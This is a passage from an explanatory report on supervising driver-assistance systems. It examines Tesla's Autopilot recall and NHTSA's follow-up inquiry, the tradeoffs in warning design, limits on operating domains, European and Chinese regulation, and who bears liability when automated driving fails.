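There is a reasonable case for adjusting reminders to the situation, since many are false alarms and a driver in a slow queue has more time to react than one at highway speed. But the car assesses the situation with the same perception software that the driver is supposed to be checking. If the software fails to detect a stopped vehicle, it may relax the monitoring just when the driver needs to intervene. At 65 mph, the average delay from holding a phone or similar device adds 39 metres to the distance a car travels before the driver takes over.

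Tesla could test whether the change is safe by comparing how often drivers miss errors under the old and new rules. Fewer reminders would not be evidence either way, because they could mean drivers had become more attentive or the software less strict.

### Late warnings and false alarms

Drivers need early warnings, but they stop responding if most of the warnings are false, which can happen even with a detector that rarely raises false alarms in clear conditions. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor for one minute in every 2,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 33 hours of driving, the driver will hear about 21 warnings, of which about 20 will be false.

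Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. If the images have to look poor for four seconds instead of one, the system no longer warns the driver about every brief shadow from a bridge. But at 65 mph, the car travels 87 metres in the extra three seconds.

The FSD visibility investigation is partly about this delay. NHTSA (2026) is examining how well the updated detection works and which cars can run it. Any car whose computer is too old to run the update would keep the original defect. Tesla estimates that the update may have affected three of nine crashes, but that estimate does not establish how well the detection works or which cars can run it.

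The car can also respond to weak evidence without sounding an alarm. If it slows from 70 to 55 mph when visibility becomes doubtful, the distance it needs to stop with hard braking falls from 70 metres to 43. If there turns out to be no hazard, the driver loses a little time rather than some trust in the system. Slowing too often would annoy drivers, though, and owners reported sudden reductions in speed as phantom braking.

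None of this helps when the software cannot detect that anything is wrong. If a network scores an overturned truck as empty road with high confidence, nothing triggers a warning. A second source of information that fails for different reasons can reveal the error. For example, the car could warn the driver when radar detects an object that the cameras do not, as long as it can filter out false echoes.

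A display can also let the driver find errors that the software has missed. Wang and colleagues tested this in the simulator study of silent failures described earlier. They projected onto the driver's view of the road boxes around the objects the car had detected, a line showing its planned path, both, or neither. If a pedestrian had no box, or the line ran through her, an alert driver could see that the car was about to make a mistake.

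The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, on a scale with a maximum of 7. The planned path did not clearly raise awareness, but it raised trust by about 16 points, against a study-wide average of 46. Showing both the boxes and the path raised trust by 21 points but produced less awareness than the boxes alone. The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. However, Wang and colleagues found that drivers with greater awareness took over more successfully, so a display may help indirectly.

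With only 12 drivers for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trust result is still a reason for caution, because a display that makes people trust the car more without helping them notice its errors could increase complacency. The boxes in the experiment were also designed to show every perception error, which the display in a car with an end-to-end network may not do.

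### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's December 2023 recall (23V-838) is the largest public test of a software remedy for poor driver supervision. It covered 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot and followed an investigation of more than two years.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes that investigation. The agency analysed 956 crashes and excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated, which left 467. At least 13 crashes, which killed 14 people, involved foreseeable misuse of the system. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined "weak usage controls" with a high degree of control over the car, which led drivers to trust the system more than they should have.

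The remedy had five parts:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers might not realise that steering assistance had switched off | An optional setting that turns on Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, and turns off steering and cruise control together if the driver overrides the steering |
| Autopilot could operate off the highway | Stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs |
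| Drivers stopped paying attention just after turning it on | More monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers repeatedly ignored warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs |
| Alerts were hard to see | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y |

NHTSA opened inquiry RQ24009 into the remedy on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) identifies 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. These crashes fell into the same three groups as the earlier ones.

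| Type of crash | Original investigation | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver accidentally turned off the steering assistance | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The proportions are almost identical, so the remedy does not appear to have eliminated any one type. But 20 crashes are too few to reveal a moderate change, and a remedy that halved all three types would leave the proportions the same. Determining whether the crash rate fell would also require the number of miles driven.

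NHTSA's other concerns are more specific. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after the recall. It had released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, problems NHTSA had raised before the recall. NHTSA said in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) that it would consider why those updates were not part of the recall.

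Koopman told the Associated Press that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The company's motives are unknown, but the optional setting supports part of his criticism. A driver who doesn't know he is prone to confusing two modes has little reason to search a menu for a setting to prevent it.

Tesla installed the update on nearly all the recalled cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 90% of the cars as remedied in the first quarterly report and 98.8% by the end of 2025. Such high completion is an advantage of software recalls, but the figures don't show how many owners turned on the optional setting or whether anyone drove more attentively.

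NHTSA had published no closing report on RQ24009 by 5 December 2026, more than two and a half years after the inquiry began. Tesla's answers were due on 1 July 2024, and in August NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) extended the deadline for some of them. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a list compiled from agency data, listed the inquiry as open in April 2026.

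The investigation into Tesla's parking feature, Actually Smart Summon, ended sooner. NHTSA closed it in April 2026 after software updates, although it had reports of about 100 crashes among nearly 2.6 million cars. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the crashes mainly happened at low speed and that nobody was hurt. A regulator can reasonably accept weaker proof of a repair when the remaining failures cause only minor damage.

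### Evidence that a repair has worked

Installing an update on every car does not prove that the update works. Waymo, whose robotaxis operate at Level 4, recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing. It finished updating the fleet on 17 November 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy because most of the incidents it had identified came after that date. These incidents show that the update did not eliminate the problem, although the failure rate could still have fallen, since the period after the update was long and the fleet may have driven more miles.

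A regulator should first ask the manufacturer to predict the effect of a repair. NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had calculated how many crashes the single-pull setting would prevent, and how it had done so. A prediction made before release sets a standard for judging the result. If Tesla had predicted a 50% reduction in crashes and achieved 5%, it could not easily present the result as a success.

The regulator then needs crash counts and mileage for comparable cars. NHTSA asked for weekly mileage with Autopilot on and the remedy installed, with Autopilot on and no remedy, and with Autopilot off. Comparing the first two groups in the same week removes much of the effect of weather and season, but not the differences between owners, since people who install updates promptly may drive differently from those who delay.

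Manufacturers could solve that problem by releasing an update in two stages and assigning cars to each stage at random. Suppose a million cars receive it four weeks before another million, and each group drives 300 million miles with the system on during those weeks. If the relevant crashes normally occur once per 5 million miles, the group without the update should have about 60. An update that halved the rate would leave about 30 in the other group, a difference that chance would produce only about once in 500 trials. A 10% improvement would leave 54, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Half of the owners would wait four weeks for a repair, so this design suits a remedy of uncertain value better than one for an obvious and deadly fault.

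NHTSA requested weekly counts of warnings, but these are harder to interpret. A rise after an update could mean that the monitoring had become stricter or that drivers had become less attentive. To separate the two, reviewers could apply the same definition of distraction to randomly chosen cabin recordings from before and after the update, using only those that owners had agreed to share.

For a specific driving error, such as the one in Joppa, the regulator can ask for the replays and clean runs described earlier. The manufacturer should also report later changes to the remedy. If Tesla makes a monitor less sensitive six months after a recall, the earlier results no longer apply to the cars on the road.

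Regulators should publish enough of the evidence for others to check it. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response in the FSD visibility investigation, so no public version exists. Source code and detailed designs may deserve that protection, but secrecy is much harder to justify for the number of crashes and miles before and after a repair.

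### Limiting where and when the system works

A manufacturer can also stop people from using a system where it performs badly. The car compares its position with a map of approved roads, and the system won't engage elsewhere. The car can apply similar limits based on speed, rain or light. Unlike a warning, these limits don't depend on the driver's response.

NHTSA was concerned that drivers could use Autopilot off the highway. In the recall, Tesla required more attention near traffic lights and stop signs, which was a weaker remedy than blocking Autopilot on those roads. Blocking it on slippery roads might also have prevented some of the 145 crashes there, in which drivers were using the system outside Tesla's recommendations. The car would have to recognise a slippery road before it began to slide, perhaps from wiper use or a weather report, and it would miss some patches of ice.

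Restricting a system to certain roads doesn't prevent failures on those roads. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened on highways where Ford allowed the system to operate. Capping BlueCruise's speed below 62 mph would have been more relevant, because the system could then have responded to stationary objects. The cap would also have shortened the distance needed to stop under hard braking from 80 metres at 75 mph to 55 metres. But a car travelling at 61 mph in 75 mph traffic is itself a hazard, so drivers would probably turn the system off.

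A limit therefore replaces supervised driving with manual driving, which also causes crashes. If FSD reduces major collisions on city streets, keeping it off them could do more harm than good. The case for a limit is strongest when the failure is severe and well understood, and the benefit of using the system under the restricted conditions is small or unproven.

### European and Chinese rules

American regulators don't approve supervised driving systems before they go on sale, whereas European authorities check a vehicle's design first, a procedure called type approval. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, draw the same contrast for more highly automated cars, for which the United States relies on voluntary self-assessment by manufacturers.

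UN Regulation 171 sets the requirements for Level 2 systems in Europe and other countries that apply it. Tesla told European regulators that FSD conflicts with the regulation and asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres on its own, on highways and other roads, without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can monitor them. A third would let it start a manoeuvre even if the monitoring has found the driver inattentive. The fourth would allow harder cornering, and the fifth would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic.

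Tesla argues that rules written for deterministic software don't suit a network that learns from human driving, and that some of them prevent safe manoeuvres. This is persuasive in some cases. If a lorry is drifting into the lane, the car shouldn't wait for a distracted driver before moving away. But the third exemption also covers optional manoeuvres, such as overtaking. Tesla's evidence is that only 2.5% of FSD's 513 million lane changes followed a monitoring warning, but that is still about 13 million lane changes.

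For the speed exemption, Tesla examined 708 random European samples in which FSD exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. Matching the speed of traffic can reduce conflicts with other cars, but it also gives the driver less time to catch an error. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver would have had more than twice as long to react at the posted limit.

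Tesla applied for approval of FSD under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that is at least as safe as the rules require. Customers in five European countries were using FSD under national approvals by August 2026, but the EU has not yet decided whether to approve it across the EU. Because these approvals depend on evidence of equivalent safety, regulators are well placed to require ongoing crash data as a condition.

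In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft of a mandatory national standard for what it calls combined driver assistance, and proposed that it take effect in 2027. The draft would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and would require systems to pass track and road tests. Unlike a recall, these tests can catch common weaknesses before customers encounter them. They are much less likely to reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000 passes, so China will also need good records from cars on the road.

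### Removing the need for supervision

Some engineers see all these measures as repairs to a bad division of labour between driver and car. People supervise a nearly perfect machine poorly, as the earlier calculation of combined risk shows. These engineers therefore argue that the manufacturer should either leave the driver in charge or take full responsibility in conditions the car can handle, as at Levels 3 and 4.

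This removes the problem of driver complacency, but the software then has to handle every error the driver used to catch. Owners logged a critical intervention about every 1,950 miles, so FSD is not ready to drive unsupervised on the same mix of roads, even if some of those interventions were not needed to prevent a crash. The manufacturer has to find a smaller set of roads and conditions in which serious errors are far rarer.

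Level 3 also depends on timely warnings, because the car can still ask the driver to take over. If a driver needs ten seconds to put down a book and understand the scene, a car at 65 mph has to recognise a problem 290 metres ahead or drive safely on its own for that distance. A car that relies only on cameras can do neither once it enters a dust cloud. Silent failures are more dangerous at Level 3 than at Level 2, because the driver is not required to watch the road.

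A Level 4 car that cannot continue must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping on the shoulder. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible reasons, from flash ice and sensor faults to passengers' behaviour. They note that a stopped car is not necessarily safe and that existing rules are vague about what happens next. Under EU rules, the car may leave its stopping place only after its own checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. In Germany, a remote operator may have to approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes. Swiss rules allow only a driver at the scene to move the car if the automated system cannot.

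The remote operator's job resembles supervising a car from the driver's seat, which drivers do badly. The operator may wait a long time with little to do, then have to understand an unfamiliar scene from incomplete data while responsible for several cars. Kröger and Brettin think errors are likely, at least at first. They base this on an analysis of the task, not an experiment, but it is consistent with the research on vigilance. However, the car has usually stopped, so the operator may have minutes to decide, compared with two seconds for a supervising driver.

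Supporters of supervised systems reply that if FSD reduces crashes now, limiting it to a few highways until Level 4 is ready would give up that benefit for years. They add that supervised cars encounter far more roads and rare events than a small robotaxi fleet, which helps engineers improve the software. The first argument depends on the disputed crash comparisons. The second is sound but doesn't justify lax monitoring, since cars can collect much of the same data in shadow mode while people drive.

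A car could take full responsibility in slow highway traffic and offer supervised driving elsewhere, provided the driver always knows which mode is on. Mode confusion was one of the problems the Autopilot recall was meant to solve, so a car that switches between Levels 2 and 3 would need a much clearer signal than a small icon.

### Who pays for a failure

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often take the blame for failures of automated systems over which they had little control. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

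Supervised driving can fit this description well. A driver who has two seconds to correct an error after the system has worked flawlessly for months is legally responsible for a task that few people could do. But drivers are sometimes at fault. The driver in the Philadelphia crash had been drinking and was speeding, and the jury in the Benavides case assigned most of the fault to the driver. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA usefully treated *foreseeable* misuse as evidence of a design problem, an approach under which neither the driver's mistake nor the manufacturer's excuses the other.

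Making the manufacturer liable for damage gives it a direct financial reason to look for rare errors that no single owner could reproduce. In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses that its automated parking system caused in China, so owners could claim from BYD instead of their insurers. If a million cars each parked themselves 200 times a year, one attempt in 50,000 caused damage, and the average repair cost 5,000 yuan, BYD would pay 20 million yuan a year. A software improvement that halved the failures would save it 10 million yuan a year.

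Parking is an easy place to start because speeds are low and injuries are rare. A similar promise for highway driving at Level 2 would make the manufacturer pay for crashes that an attentive driver could have prevented. The manufacturer might respond by monitoring drivers more strictly or by refusing to cover those who looked away from the road. Drivers might also supervise less carefully if they knew the manufacturer would pay. The incentives are clearer at Levels 3 and 4, where the manufacturer has already told the driver that supervision is unnecessary.

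A guarantee cannot protect a driver from criminal charges. Its value also depends on how the parties establish what happened. If only the manufacturer can read the logs, it controls the evidence for claims it would have to pay. A fair scheme would automatically give owners the relevant records, including those that show whether the system was on, what it detected and when the driver took over.
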